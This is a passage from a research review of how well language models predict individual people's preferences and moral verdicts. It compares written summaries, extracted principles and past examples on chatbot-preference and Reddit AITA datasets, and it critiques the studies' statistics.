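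The two studies got different results on PRISM. Sorensen and colleagues found that profiles did slightly better than examples, while Ryan and colleagues found that examples did clearly better than personas with the 70B model. Sorensen and colleagues used only the first turn of each conversation, which left a handful of choices per person. Ryan and colleagues used every turn and had a median of 22 pairs, so their model had more examples to select from. They also had many more ratings overall, and their result for the largest model is more reliable.

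### When a summary wins

Summaries have done better than histories in some studies of consumer choices and persuasion. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark of product choices, GPT-5.2 turned each user's history into a list of preferences, and three models then picked a product using either the list or the history. Using the list instead of the history raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 23.2% to 24.4% and Qwen3-235B's from 22.9% to 24.8%. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about the same with the history (25.4%) and the list (25.3%).

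One would expect this pattern if a summary helps by supplying reasoning done in advance to the weaker model that applies it, since GPT-5.2 had no stronger model to help it. But the evidence is thin, because the test had 500 shopping sessions and the gains amount to about six and ten more correct picks.

Ryan and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since the advantage of examples over personas was largest for the largest model. Sorensen and colleagues used a small model to make the predictions and a much stronger one to write the profiles, which should have favoured the profiles, but examples still did better. This is likely because the small model was fine-tuned to use examples. A small model that is only prompted may be much worse at using them.

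A longer history can also make predictions worse. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) concerns predictions of what will persuade a particular user. When a model received the user's latest 10, 50, 100 or 500 records directly, its predictions got worse as the number of records grew, and they were much worse than those of a system that retrieved relevant records and wrote a profile from them. In *APeB*, going from 60 to 240 records didn't help. By contrast, the fine-tuned model of Sorensen and colleagues kept improving up to 32 examples on OpinionQA, although the first eight lowered the loss by 0.117 and the next 24 by only 0.041.

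But the persuasion study's system both retrieves relevant records and summarizes them, while the direct method uses the most recent records, relevant or not. The benefit might come entirely from retrieval. A fairer test would give the applying model the retrieved records without a summary.

Retrieval also lets a system tailor a summary to the case it is predicting. Suppose the woman from the first example has judged two hundred quarrels, and the new one is about the father who won't pay for his daughter's wedding. The system could pick out her verdicts on money and promises and leave out the poker night. The preference lists in *APeB* have a similar advantage, because GPT-5.2 received the user's current query when it wrote them. A constitution or value profile has to work for cases that nobody has seen yet, so its writer can't tailor it to the next one. Success with a summary written for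 one decision is therefore weak evidence that a fixed list of principles would beat past verdicts.

Training the model that writes the summaries might improve fixed summaries. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, found that a model that was prompted but not trained often wrote summaries that were too generic or focused on one aspect of what the user liked. They had a model write several summaries of a user's history, each meant to help predict one later choice, without showing it what the user chose. They discarded the summaries that failed to predict that choice and merged the rest. They trained their model on such data, then rewarded it according to the probability that another model, given only the summary, assigned to the user's actual choice. This fits the goal of predicting held-out verdicts better than asking for a plausible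 description does.

Training can also make summaries unreadable, which is one reason Sorensen and colleagues avoided it. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a penalty when the summaries move too far from what the untrained model would write. The summaries became shorter during training even though the objective didn't reward brevity, probably because details that didn't help distinguish preferred from rejected replies earned no reward. The shorter prompts cut the text the applying model has to process by up to a factor of ten. Chen and colleagues mainly measured whether the summaries led to better personalized replies, which is a different test from predicting a person's next judgment.

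## Experiments on the number, breadth and combination of principles

The comparisons between summaries and examples kept the summary fixed. Other experiments vary how many principles the summary contains, how often they apply and how a model combines them. Nearly all of these other experiments use choices between two chatbot replies, so their results apply to moral judgments only by analogy.

### Original and reversed preferences

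Findeis and colleagues tested ICAI on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of chatbot replies. Four people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was the label. GPT-4o wrote constitutions of five principles from 65 pairs, and a model then applied them to 65 other pairs. The researchers repeated the experiment with every label reversed. As a baseline, the same model picked the reply it judged better without a constitution.

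| Predictor | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a constitution | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o with a constitution | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o without a constitution, answers inverted | 28.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo without a constitution | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with a constitution | 67.4% | 39.5% |
| Small reward model | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the training pairs | 69.2% | 38.5% |

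On the original labels, the constitutions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by four points and raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's by less than three. Neither change is good evidence of an effect, because a score on 65 pairs has a standard error of about six points. Averaging over six runs doesn't remove this error if the runs used the same test set, which they probably did, since the baseline scores hardly varied between runs.

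On the reversed labels, GPT-4o improved from 27% to 66%. When Findeis and colleagues used all 648 pairs, half for training and half for testing, it improved from 34% to 61%. Using five times as many training pairs therefore didn't make the constitutions noticeably better.

Reversed labels are a weak stand-in for a person with unusual values because, as with the opposed synthetic set, a model only has to learn to choose the reply it would otherwise reject. Inverting every answer of the baseline model gets 72% of the reversed labels right without any principles (third row of the table), which is more than the constitutions achieved.

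People with unusual values are rarely unusual about everything. A rater might share the common view of lying and cruelty but believe that adult children must obey their parents, and so disagree with most people about one quarrel in five. A model that always predicts the common verdict would be right about her 80% of the time, and one that always predicts the opposite would be right 20% of the time. To do better than 80%, a model needs a constitution that identifies the quarrels in which she departs from the common view. Experiments with reversed labels don't test whether a constitution can do this.

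Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles may evoke an "opposite persona", so that the model chooses the worse reply even when no principle applies. Accuracy on the reversed labels rose from 66% to 70% when they left duplicate principles in the constitutions, which fits this idea because duplicates add no information. However, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

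### Which steps of ICAI matter

Findeis and colleagues also removed or changed individual steps of the algorithm. The synthetic scores in the table were measured on the same pairs used to generate the constitutions.

| Version of ICAI | Reversed AlpacaEval | Synthetic, orthogonal | Synthetic, aligned | Synthetic, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 66.4% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| One prompt and one principle per pair | 65.9% | 82.2% | 89.4% | 62.8% |
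| Five pairs per prompt | 72.1% | 83.3% | 98.3% | 69.4% |
| Duplicates kept | 70.0% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 83.9% |
| No testing or filtering | 40.8% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% |

Removing the tests of candidate principles lowered scores the most, by 26 points on AlpacaEval, consistent with the earlier losses on the synthetic sets. A language model can easily write a principle that sounds right for one pair, but many such principles favour the wrong reply in other pairs. Generating only one principle per pair, from a single prompt, also lowered the score on every dataset, by 0.5 to 22 points. Putting five pairs in a prompt or keeping duplicates helped on some datasets and hurt on others, so those results don't support a general recommendation.

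The fine-tuned reward model has 400 million parameters. Findeis and colleagues trained it on 55 of the 65 pairs and used the other ten to decide which version to keep. On the reversed labels its accuracy stayed below chance, at 38.5% in one of their tables and 46.6% in another, and training on 324 pairs raised it only to 50%. The constitutions needed less data to overcome initial preferences that contradicted the labels. But GPT-4o is a far more capable model, and the advantage disappears on the original labels, where the tuned reward model scored 69% and GPT-4o with a constitution scored 68%. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model with plenty of data could do better than their method. In the persona experiments on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, reward models trained on many users' choices did beat every prompted method.

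### Five combination rules compared

In June 2026, Clifford and colleagues ran a much larger test on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with 520 to 800 training pairs and 128 to 400 test pairs from each. Six models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, each wrote and applied their own principles. For each combination of dataset and model, the researchers greedily selected 30 principles to maximize the training accuracy of their majority vote. The table shows averages over the 18 combinations, with margins of error of about two points. ICAI+ is the researchers' version of ICAI with rewritten principles.

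| Combination rule | ICAI, training | ICAI, test | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Priority order | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Boosted trees | 68.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

With ICAI's principles, the majority vote is the most accurate rule in training, but its accuracy falls by nine points on new pairs, partly because the greedy search selects principles that happen to correct each other's mistakes on the training pairs. In a separate comparison, whose averages differ slightly from those in the table, Clifford and colleagues also selected principles by hits minus misses alone. The majority vote was more accurate with the greedy search in training (70.5% to 66.8%), but slightly more accurate with the simple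 ranking on test pairs (62.7% to 61.5%). The greedy search still produced more varied lists, which are more informative to read.

The model judge's score drops only two points from training to test. Its predictions depend partly on tendencies it had before it was given these data, which can't overfit to the training pairs.

Rewriting the principles raised the majority vote's accuracy on test pairs by four points and the judge's by one, which brought the majority vote almost level with the judge. Averaged over the six models, the majority vote gained about six points on AlpacaEval and three each on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The judge's accuracy rose on AlpacaEval, which has the smallest test set, but hardly changed on the other two datasets.

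Similar accuracy doesn't mean that two rules make the same predictions. With ICAI's principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of test pairs. Each pair has only two possible answers, so exactly one of the rules is right whenever they disagree. If the judge alone is right in a share x of all pairs and the majority vote alone in a share y, then

x + y = 26.6% and x − y = 64.5% − 60.7% = 3.8%

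so x is 15.2% and y is 11.4%. The judge wins only 57% of the disagreements. After the rewriting, agreement rises to 78.4%, and the judge wins 52% of the remaining disagreements. The same written constitution therefore gives different answers for more than a fifth of the pairs, depending on a rule that the constitution doesn't state, and neither answer is much more reliable than the other.

The single decision tree agreed with the priority order on 95.5% of pairs after the rewriting, but with the majority vote on only 83.7%. This fits the proof that small trees can easily represent a ranking of principles but not a count of votes.

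### How many principles help

To choose the length of their constitutions, Clifford and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the majority vote against the number of principles. With ICAI+, accuracy fluctuates at first for some datasets and models, and adding principles beyond 20 to 30 brings little improvement. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy then falls because weaker principles start to outvote better ones. ICAI+ is more accurate than ICAI at every length.

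A fall like this is to be expected when each vote has equal weight and the good principles run out. ICAI+ generated only 50 candidates per run, so a constitution of 30 already includes most of them. The fall would be smaller if the principles were applied in order of priority, because a weak principle at the end of the list would count only when no better one applied.

The principles also overlap heavily, so they tend to be wrong on the same pairs. The average ICAI+ principle applies to about half of the pairs and is right in about 62% of the test pairs to which it applies. With 30 principles, a typical pair gets around 15 votes. If the principles made their mistakes independently, a majority of 15 votes would be right about 84% of the time. Their actual accuracy is 64.6%, barely better than that of one average principle. Several principles about detail or completeness will favour the same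 reply and all be wrong when a person chose the other one, so adding principles helps only if the new ones are wrong on different pairs.

On the synthetic data with three known principles, most of the improvement came from the first five extracted principles. Improvement continued over more principles on real data, possibly because chat preferences depend on more considerations, but the two curves also come from different rules for combining principles. Each real dataset mixes the choices of many people, who may follow different principles. These experiments can't show whether the curve for a single rater would be steeper and end higher.

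Short lists of principles can fail on data that covers many kinds of requests. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turned about 20 preference pairs at a time into principles and then into instructions for a chatbot. On a dataset of general helpfulness, the instructions scored 0.55, where chance is 0.50. Fine-tuning the chatbot on about 1,000 pairs scored 0.70, so the instructions missed a pattern in the data. In more specialized fields such as computer code, the instructions often beat fine-tuning, and using 50 pairs instead of 20 did not reliably improve the results. However, these tests measure the quality of new replies, not how well anyone can predict a person's choices.

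### Narrow and broad principles

The 30 principles in Clifford and colleagues' ICAI constitutions each applied to 14% of the training pairs on average, compared with 51% for ICAI+. When DeepSeek v3.1 wrote the principles for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to only two of the 520 training pairs and was right both times. At least half of these principles applied to none of the 128 test pairs.

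Narrow principles tend to look more accurate in training than they are on new pairs. A principle that predicts no better than a coin flip still has a 25% chance of being right about both pairs if it applies to only two. Averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset and model, the accuracy of ICAI's principles fell from about 72% in training to 60% on test pairs, while that of ICAI+'s broader principles fell only from 66% to 62%.

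*Beyond Preferences* describes a simple correction, which adds a constant α to the denominator when scoring a principle:

score = correct votes / (applicable cases + α)

If α were 5, a principle right in two out of two cases would score 29%, and one right in 70 out of 100 would score 67%. Without the constant, the first would rank higher. Like ICAI's minimum coverage, this correction penalizes principles about rare situations, which matters only if such situations are among the cases to be predicted.

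Henneking and Beger found some evidence that more general principles predict better. They took 1,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs from UltraFeedback, selecting only pairs whose replies were rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. ICAI reached 71.2% accuracy on the test pairs. Asking for more general principles and keeping the most central one from each group raised this to 73.8%, and grouping similar pairs first raised it to 76.2%. On 500 ordinary pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the two replies often differ only subtly, all three methods scored between 60% and 61%.

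But a principle can cover more cases by becoming vaguer. One of the ICAI+ principles favours the reply with "the most correct and complete essential information", unless too much detail obscures it. This covers almost any pair of replies, but somebody still has to decide which reply is correct and which details are essential. The earlier moral example, "Treat people fairly", has the same problem.

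The prompt for collecting votes adds to this problem. Clifford and colleagues instruct the model to abstain only if a principle can't apply, and to choose the reply that fits better overall when uncertain. High coverage may therefore include votes that reflect the model's general preference and depend very little on the principle.

Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered an ICAI principle applicable, they favoured the same reply 72% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The figure for ICAI+ was 73%, so the rewriting hardly helped. A single model agreed with its own earlier votes only 80.5% of the time, even with the sampling temperature set to zero to reduce randomness. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore noise, and the rest reflects different interpretations of the text.

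### The applying model's share of the accuracy

Suppose that a constitution settles a share c of the cases and is right in a share a of those. In the other cases the applying model follows its own opinion, which is right in a share b. The total accuracy is then

c · a + (1 − c) · b

With c at 30%, a at 70% and b at 65%, overall accuracy is 66.5%. If the model's own opinion is right 65% of the time in every kind of case, the model would score 65% without the constitution, so the constitution adds c · (a − b), or 1.5 points. A model that guessed at random whenever the principles didn't apply would score 56%.

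Findeis and colleagues told their judge to choose at random in such cases. Clifford and colleagues asked theirs which reply was better overall, based on the principles, which lets the judge rely more on its own opinion. Their results on PRISM suggest that it did. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini wrote very different constitutions from the same conversations. DeepSeek's included principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern. GPT-4o-mini's included some about cleaning steps, cash flow and failed recipes, which can't apply to many conversations in a dataset about values and controversial topics. But when each model judged test pairs with its own constitution, they reached 65.7% and 66.0%. A majority vote with GPT-4o-mini's principles reached only 60.8%.

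Clifford and colleagues didn't test their judges without a constitution, so the exact effect of the principles is unknown. The experiments by Findeis and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In their larger AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o without a constitution matched 34% of the reversed labels, which means it matched about 66% of the original ones. With a constitution, Clifford and colleagues' GPT-4o judge scored 64% on AlpacaEval using ICAI and 68% using ICAI+. The two studies used different test pairs and prompts, but there is no sign that the constitutions produced a large gain.

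Another useful control is to give the model an irrelevant constitution. On the harmlessness data, Henneking and Beger's model scored 60.7% with ICAI's principles and 56.6% with principles about matters such as cats and dogs, so the extracted principles account for about four of the eleven points above chance.

Krishnan and colleagues made the missing comparison by having the same judge predict people's preferences with and without principles. With principles, the judge counted how many each reply satisfied and predicted that people preferred the reply with the higher count. The test used 300 held-out pairs for each kind of choice except the last, which had 44.

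| Kind of choice | Judge alone | Judge counting principles |
|---|---|---|
| Code with and without planted bugs | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Secure and insecure code | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Therapists' replies | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Technical answers | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Admitting the limits of one's knowledge | 77.3% | 72.7% |

The average rises from 77.3% to 80.6%, but only because of the code-security data. Without that data, the judge alone scores about one point higher. The formula implies this, since principles add most where the model's own opinion is a poor predictor. On moral questions, a model can usually guess the common verdict, so principles extracted from a typical rater's verdicts may add very little even if they describe that rater well. They can add more for someone who often disagrees with the common view.

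The same principles can also give different results depending on which model applies them. Findeis and colleagues gave their best constitution for the reversed AlpacaEval labels to three models. GPT-4o, which had written it, reached 70%, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku reached 59% and 60%. All three did much better with the constitution than without it, so the text was informative. But the 70% accuracy depends on GPT-4o applying the constitution, and another model could lose half of the advantage over chance.

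### Evidence from moral dilemmas

No study has varied the number of principles that a language model extracts from one person's moral verdicts. The closest recent experiment is in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). In it, 450 people each made 20 choices between two actions in everyday dilemmas, picking the action they found more ethical or understandable.

Their method uses dimensions instead of rules. A language model lists reasons for choosing either of two actions and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition. It then compares actions on each dimension, and the researchers use these comparisons to find a direction for that dimension in the numerical representation of the actions. They estimate ten weights for each person from that person's choices. To predict a new choice, they multiply the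 difference between the two actions on each dimension by the person's weight for it and add up the results.

Scoring actions on weighted dimensions avoids two problems with lists of principles. Every dimension gives every action a score, so none is too narrow to apply, and the weights determine how to resolve conflicts. The weights can differ between people, so honesty could count far more than social harmony for one person and far less for another. However, a weighted sum can't easily express exceptions, such as honesty mattering less when someone is in danger.

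Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted each choice from the same person's other choices. Accuracy was 8.1 points higher with the ten named dimensions than with ten random directions, so the content of the dimensions matters, not only their small number. The named dimensions also predicted choices better than the ten directions along which the actions vary most, although they capture only 58% as much of the variation. Dimensions that cover more of the differences between cases evidently don't always cover more of what people care about.

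However, random directions are a weak baseline. Most people probably favour moral integrity, and a model could learn this from almost anyone's choices. The researchers didn't compare the model with the majority verdict, so the 8.1 points don't show how much it learned about individuals. They also used ten dimensions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether five would have been enough.

After each choice, some participants could correct the model by keeping or removing each of three statements about what the choice implied, such as that they prioritize moral integrity. Using these corrections raised accuracy by another 4.5 points. In a parallel study of film choices, the same kind of correction didn't improve accuracy, but participants still clearly preferred the corrected profiles. So a person's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

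Older research on dilemmas about whom to save comes closer to testing the effect of adding principles. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), researchers looked for dilemmas where a neural network predicted people's moral judgments better than a simple choice model. They wrote six principles to explain the difference. Adding these to the simple model raised its accuracy to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's. A few more principles therefore captured nearly everything the network had learned about these dilemmas. But the dilemmas vary in only a few ways, people rather than a language model wrote the principles, and the model predicted the judgments of users in general.

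*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) estimated personal weights on a fixed set of principles. It used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge whom a self-driving car should spare. The model learned from eight of each visitor's thirteen verdicts and predicted the other five. It assumed that members of a group have similar weights, so one person's verdicts helped to estimate another person's weights. Its accuracy improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128, and was higher than that of a model without individual weights. A model that estimated each person's weights separately couldn't benefit from the additional people. When each person gives so few verdicts, it may work better to learn the principles from many people and only the weights from the individual.

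## Moral verdicts observed on Reddit

Some users of the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole have given thousands of verdicts, usually with reasons, while visitors to the Moral Machine gave thirteen each. The forum has over 22 million subscribers, according to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025). Its archive shows how the same person judges many everyday conflicts, which is much closer to this report's subject than choices between chatbot replies.

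Commenters state their verdicts in standard codes, which *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) explains. NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is to blame and the person who posted the story is not. YTA ("you're the asshole") means the poster is to blame, ESH ("everyone sucks here") means both are, and NAH ("no assholes here") means neither is. INFO is a request for more details. Researchers can find the codes with a text search instead of guessing the verdict from the rest of the comment.

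*Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2022) counts NTA and NAH as "acceptable" and YTA and ESH as "unacceptable", and discards INFO. These two categories don't record whether a rater blames the other person. If one rater answers NAH about the father who won't pay for his daughter's wedding and another answers NTA, both find his refusal acceptable, but only the second blames the daughter.

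### Eight very active raters

The main test of a language model on such verdicts is SOLAR, in which Lee and Goldwasser studied eight very active users of the forum who had given 18,669 verdicts in total. They gave GPT-4o a conflict and some past comments or verdicts, and asked it to predict whether the rater found the poster's behaviour acceptable. The table shows macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the more common one. A conflict counts as controversial if less than 70% of commenters shared the majority verdict. The last column covers the two raters with the most lopsided verdicts.

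| What selects the material in the prompt | All conflicts | Controversial | Controversial, lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other users | 72.2 | 52.7 | 56.6 |
| Random comments by the rater | 75 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Five of the rater's titles and verdicts | 72.9 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| Five of the rater's comments | 76.8 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| The same, with contrasting verdicts | 77.4 | 57.5 | 62.3 |
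| Schwartz's basic values | 75.8 | 55.0 | 61.4 |
| Value trade-offs written by a model | 78.1 | 60.6 | 64.2 |

Across all conflicts, information about the rater adds at most 5.9 points to what GPT-4o achieves with strangers' comments. Most of that gain appears only when the prompt includes the rater's own words. Five titles with the rater's verdicts add 0.7 points, while five of the rater's comments add 4.6. A verdict of "acceptable" on "skipping a friend's wedding" doesn't reveal whether the rater thinks weddings are unimportant or that the friend had behaved badly, but a comment often does.

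However, the comparison between strangers' comments and the rater's titles and verdicts changes both the person and the kind of text. Comments by anyone may help GPT-4o by showing how people on the forum argue. If so, bare verdicts lack that help, and the 0.7-point difference understates how much they reveal about the rater. Giving GPT-4o a stranger's titles and verdicts would settle this.

In Lee and Goldwasser's results, the best method beats the next best, contrasting examples, by only 0.7 points. The test set contained about 5,600 verdicts. If the two methods disagreed on a tenth of them, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

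For the lopsided pair, the order is reversed when all conflicts count, with contrasting examples scoring 74.4 and trade-offs 73.1. A plausible reason is that someone who finds 92% of acts acceptable gives five "acceptable" verdicts in a row about 66% of the time, so five of her past comments will often include nothing she objected to. Contrasting examples avoid this problem by requiring both kinds of verdict. But the pair called only 269 acts unacceptable, and about 80 of those would be in the test set if it had the same proportions as the rest. The scores would be equal if trade-offs got about three more of those 80 right.

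GPT-4o also answered only with a 0 or a 1 and gave no probabilities, so its log loss is unknown.

### Trade-offs as a search tool

Each of these conflicts sets some values against others. To find out how a rater resolves such conflicts, Lee and Goldwasser have a language model identify which values compete in a past comment and which the rater favours. They then use embeddings of these trade-offs to find the past comments most relevant to a new conflict.

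In the earlier example of the father and the wedding, a search by topic would look for other comments about weddings. A search by trade-offs might instead find a comment in which the rater defended a woman who refused to lend her brother a car. Both cases involve a trade-off between personal freedom and family expectations, so the older comment could better predict the rater's verdict on the father.

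The trade-offs therefore determine which comments the model receives, and Lee and Goldwasser compare them with other ways of selecting examples. This makes SOLAR a form of direct prediction with a better way of finding examples, and its score of 78.1 is not evidence that a list of principles can predict moral verdicts on its own. Testing that would require putting the trade-offs in the prompt without the comments.

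Lee and Goldwasser calculate how often each rater favours one value over another. One rater puts "Boundary Awareness and Respect" above "Social Dynamics and Cultural Expectations" in 90% of the conflicts between them, and another in only 45%. A third usually favours personal autonomy except when it conflicts with respect for authority. Nearly all eight raters agree on some trade-offs, such as putting communication and relationships above "Emotional Influence and Accountability". It would be easy to turn these findings into a readable constitution of a few sentences for each rater and have GPT-4o predict held-out verdicts from it.

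The wording of the values seems to matter. Selecting comments by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, scored 75.8, one point lower than using comments without any such abstraction. Lee and Goldwasser suspect that ten fixed values are too abstract to describe how people differ over social situations. The trade-offs the model writes can be much more specific, which fits the earlier finding that a model applying a broad principle often still has to make the difficult judgment itself.

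Extracted principles can predict a rater's unseen verdicts only if the rater's preferences are stable. As evidence of stability, Lee and Goldwasser show that values with similar meanings tend to win about equally often for the same raters. For example, a person who favours autonomy over family duty should also favour independence over family duty. But a language model assigned all the value labels. If it used two similar labels interchangeably for similar comments, the two values would win about equally often even if the raters' verdicts followed no rule. It would be stronger evidence if a trade-off extracted from half of a rater's verdicts predicted the other half.

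### When the commenters disagree

GPT-4o scores 72.2 when given comments by random strangers, which is surprisingly high without any information about the rater. Lee and Goldwasser suggest that GPT-4o then makes its own judgment of the conflict, which resembles most people's when the case is not controversial. The results support this explanation, because the score drops to 52.7, hardly better than guessing, on the controversial conflicts (about 2,500 verdicts, or 45% of the test set).

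As expected, information about the rater matters most in these cases. Selecting comments by trade-offs scores 8.0 points higher than using strangers' comments and 3.2 points higher than using contrasting examples. The 3.2-point lead is harder to attribute to chance than the 0.7-point lead over all conflicts. It is the best reason to think that value trade-offs contain something useful about individuals that a search for similar comments misses.

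On controversial conflicts, however, comments have no advantage over bare verdicts. Five titles with verdicts score 56.5, and five comments score 55.7. The large benefit of comments over all conflicts must therefore come mainly from cases in which most people agree. Perhaps comments mostly help GPT-4o judge like an ordinary member of the forum, and help less with judging like the particular member whose verdict it is predicting.

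RoBERTa, a small language model that Lee and Goldwasser fine-tuned as a classifier on each rater's history separately, also did relatively well on the controversial conflicts. It scored 60.0, less than a point below selection by trade-offs. On the lopsided pair it scored only 49.4, against 64.2 for selection by trade-offs. A long history evidently contains information about unusual verdicts that five examples can't, as long as the rater has given enough verdicts of both kinds. SOLAR's published abstract accordingly stresses improvements for raters with limited data.

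None of these scores is high. If the majority's share on controversial conflicts is spread evenly between 50% and 70%, a program that always predicted the majority verdict on each conflict would be right about 60% of the time for a typical commenter, and its macro F1 would probably be similar. The best method for these eight raters scores about the same. It doesn't need anyone else's verdict on the case, which is an advantage for new conflicts, but where other people have already commented, counting their verdicts might work just as well.

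### Rules of thumb from other people

The earlier study by Lee and Goldwasser came closer to testing principles. They took the 30 most active commenters on posts in Social Chemistry 101, a dataset by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues (2020) that includes moral rules of thumb people wrote for about 30,000 situations from the forum. Each commenter had given between 298 and 965 verdicts, for a total of 14,391 verdicts on 9,663 of the situations.

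One situation is "Asking someone at the gym to stop talking to me". Its rules include that it is okay not to want to make new friends at random, and that people should be kind when an extrovert tries to talk to them. A rater who accepts the first rule will probably find the request acceptable, while one who accepts the second may not. The model has to infer from the rater's past comments which rule that person would apply.

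For many situations, the annotators had written rules for only one side, so Lee and Goldwasser added rules by reversing the judgment in existing ones until each situation had five. Some of the added rules are ones hardly anyone believes, such as "It is not okay to not want to randomly make new friends", which reverses the first rule in the gym example.

They also sorted the situations into 20 topics and kept six comments per rater for each topic, choosing those with the most words from a dictionary of moral terms. The comments differed from person to person. On pets, for example, one rater wrote mostly about whether animals were getting proper care, while another described relatives and friends whom dogs had attacked. A neural network learned how much weight to give each comment and each rule. The table shows macro F1 averaged over five runs.

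| What the classifier has | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random prediction) | 48.8 |
| The situation | 58.6 |
| The situation, after training on 66,603 more verdicts | 59.1 |
| Situation and rules of thumb | 59.7 |
| Situation and the rater's comments | 60.8 |
| Situation, comments and rules of thumb | 61.1 |

Lee and Goldwasser trained a classifier for each rater, so even the second row includes some information about the individual. Adding the rater's comments to the rules raised the score by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain. Adding the rules to the comments raised it by only 0.2 points, less than the typical variation between runs. The rules did make the predictions easier to explain, since one can look up which rule received the most weight.

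This is weak evidence against principles. Nobody derived the rules from the rater's verdicts, as a language model extracting principles would, and a 2022 classifier with a few hundred examples per rater couldn't apply a written rule nearly as well as a current language model can. Accuracy also differed by 24 points between the easiest and hardest topics, far more than between any two methods. A constitution for one rater might therefore work well for quarrels about pets and fail for quarrels about money, and an average over topics would not show this difference.

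### Reasons for the verdict itself

Plepi and colleagues ran two prediction tasks on the same Reddit data. In the first, already described, classifiers predicted a verdict from the post's title and information about the rater. In the second, the classifiers also received the rater's comment on that post, with the verdict code removed.

| New posts | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Title and rater's ID | 66.7% | 55.0 |
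| Title and average of the rater's past comments | 66.5% | 56.2 |
| Title and the rater's comment on this post | 83.0% | 79.0 |
| The same, with the best information about the rater | 84.2% | 79.7 |

Giving the classifier the rater's comment raises accuracy by about 16 points, and identifying the rater adds just over one more. Plepi and colleagues call classification with the comment "interpretation", because the rater has already judged the case and the classifier only has to identify the verdict. Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, found a similar gap when they predicted the official verdict on a whole post instead of individual raters' verdicts. Their best accuracy for posts was 62%, well below their accuracy in classifying comments.

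A study that mixes the two tasks would greatly overestimate how predictable people are. If a value profile draws on everything a rater has written on the forum, it may include the comment with the verdict it is meant to predict, or a reply in the same thread defending that verdict. Even with the verdict code removed, the remaining text can still reveal the verdict. Researchers should therefore exclude the whole thread before extracting principles from the rater's other comments.

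The classifiers saw only each post's title, which contains little of the story that the raters could read. Yet when Plepi and colleagues tried the full posts in early experiments, accuracy rose slightly and macro F1 fell. Those classifiers could process only 512 tokens at once and probably made poor use of long stories. A current language model could read the whole post, so the 2022 scores are a poor guide to how well it would do.

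Plepi and colleagues also grouped the posts by how close the people in conflict were, and concluded that information about the rater helps more with family quarrels than with quarrels between strangers or colleagues. When the method added a sample of the rater's past comments, macro F1 was 61.6 on distant relationships, 64.6 on close ones such as friendships, and 67.9 on families. But with only an ID for each rater, the scores rose almost as much, from 58.9 to 61.2 and 64.5. Verdicts on family quarrels may therefore be easier to predict for all raters. Showing that personal information matters more there would require a comparison with a classifier that has no information about the rater.

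Predictions were slightly more accurate for raters with more training verdicts. The correlation between the number of training verdicts and accuracy on new posts was 0.19 to 0.22, depending on the method, so the number of verdicts explained less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. Having more verdicts did not help with posts about quarrels between friends or partners.

### Who comments, and what they have already read

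The eight raters in SOLAR are a tiny and unusual part of the forum. Most subscribers have never judged hundreds of strangers, and people who do may have firmer or more practised opinions, which may make them easier to predict. The raters also choose which posts to comment on, so their records contain few cases that left them indifferent or undecided. Principles extracted from these records describe how a person judges the conflicts they care to discuss, and could fail on cases that somebody else selects.

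Commenters can also read other people's verdicts before giving their own. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) describes how users vote on comments and the forum adopts the top comment's verdict. Some people probably adjust their verdicts to match, and others may keep quiet when they disagree. Both would make the recorded verdicts more uniform than private opinions and so raise the score of any model that guesses the common answer. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) supports the concern that the group affects verdicts. It uses over seven million comments with verdicts on 102,998 posts to measure how divided the commenters were and how certain they sounded. A partial remedy would be to test predictions only on verdicts that commenters gave before a post had attracted many comments.

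A rater's verdict may also depend on who wrote the post. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) links judgments on this forum to bias between social groups. If a rater excuses a lie by someone of their own age or sex but condemns the same lie by others, the principle "Lying is wrong" will predict only some of their verdicts, and few raters would write down the exception.

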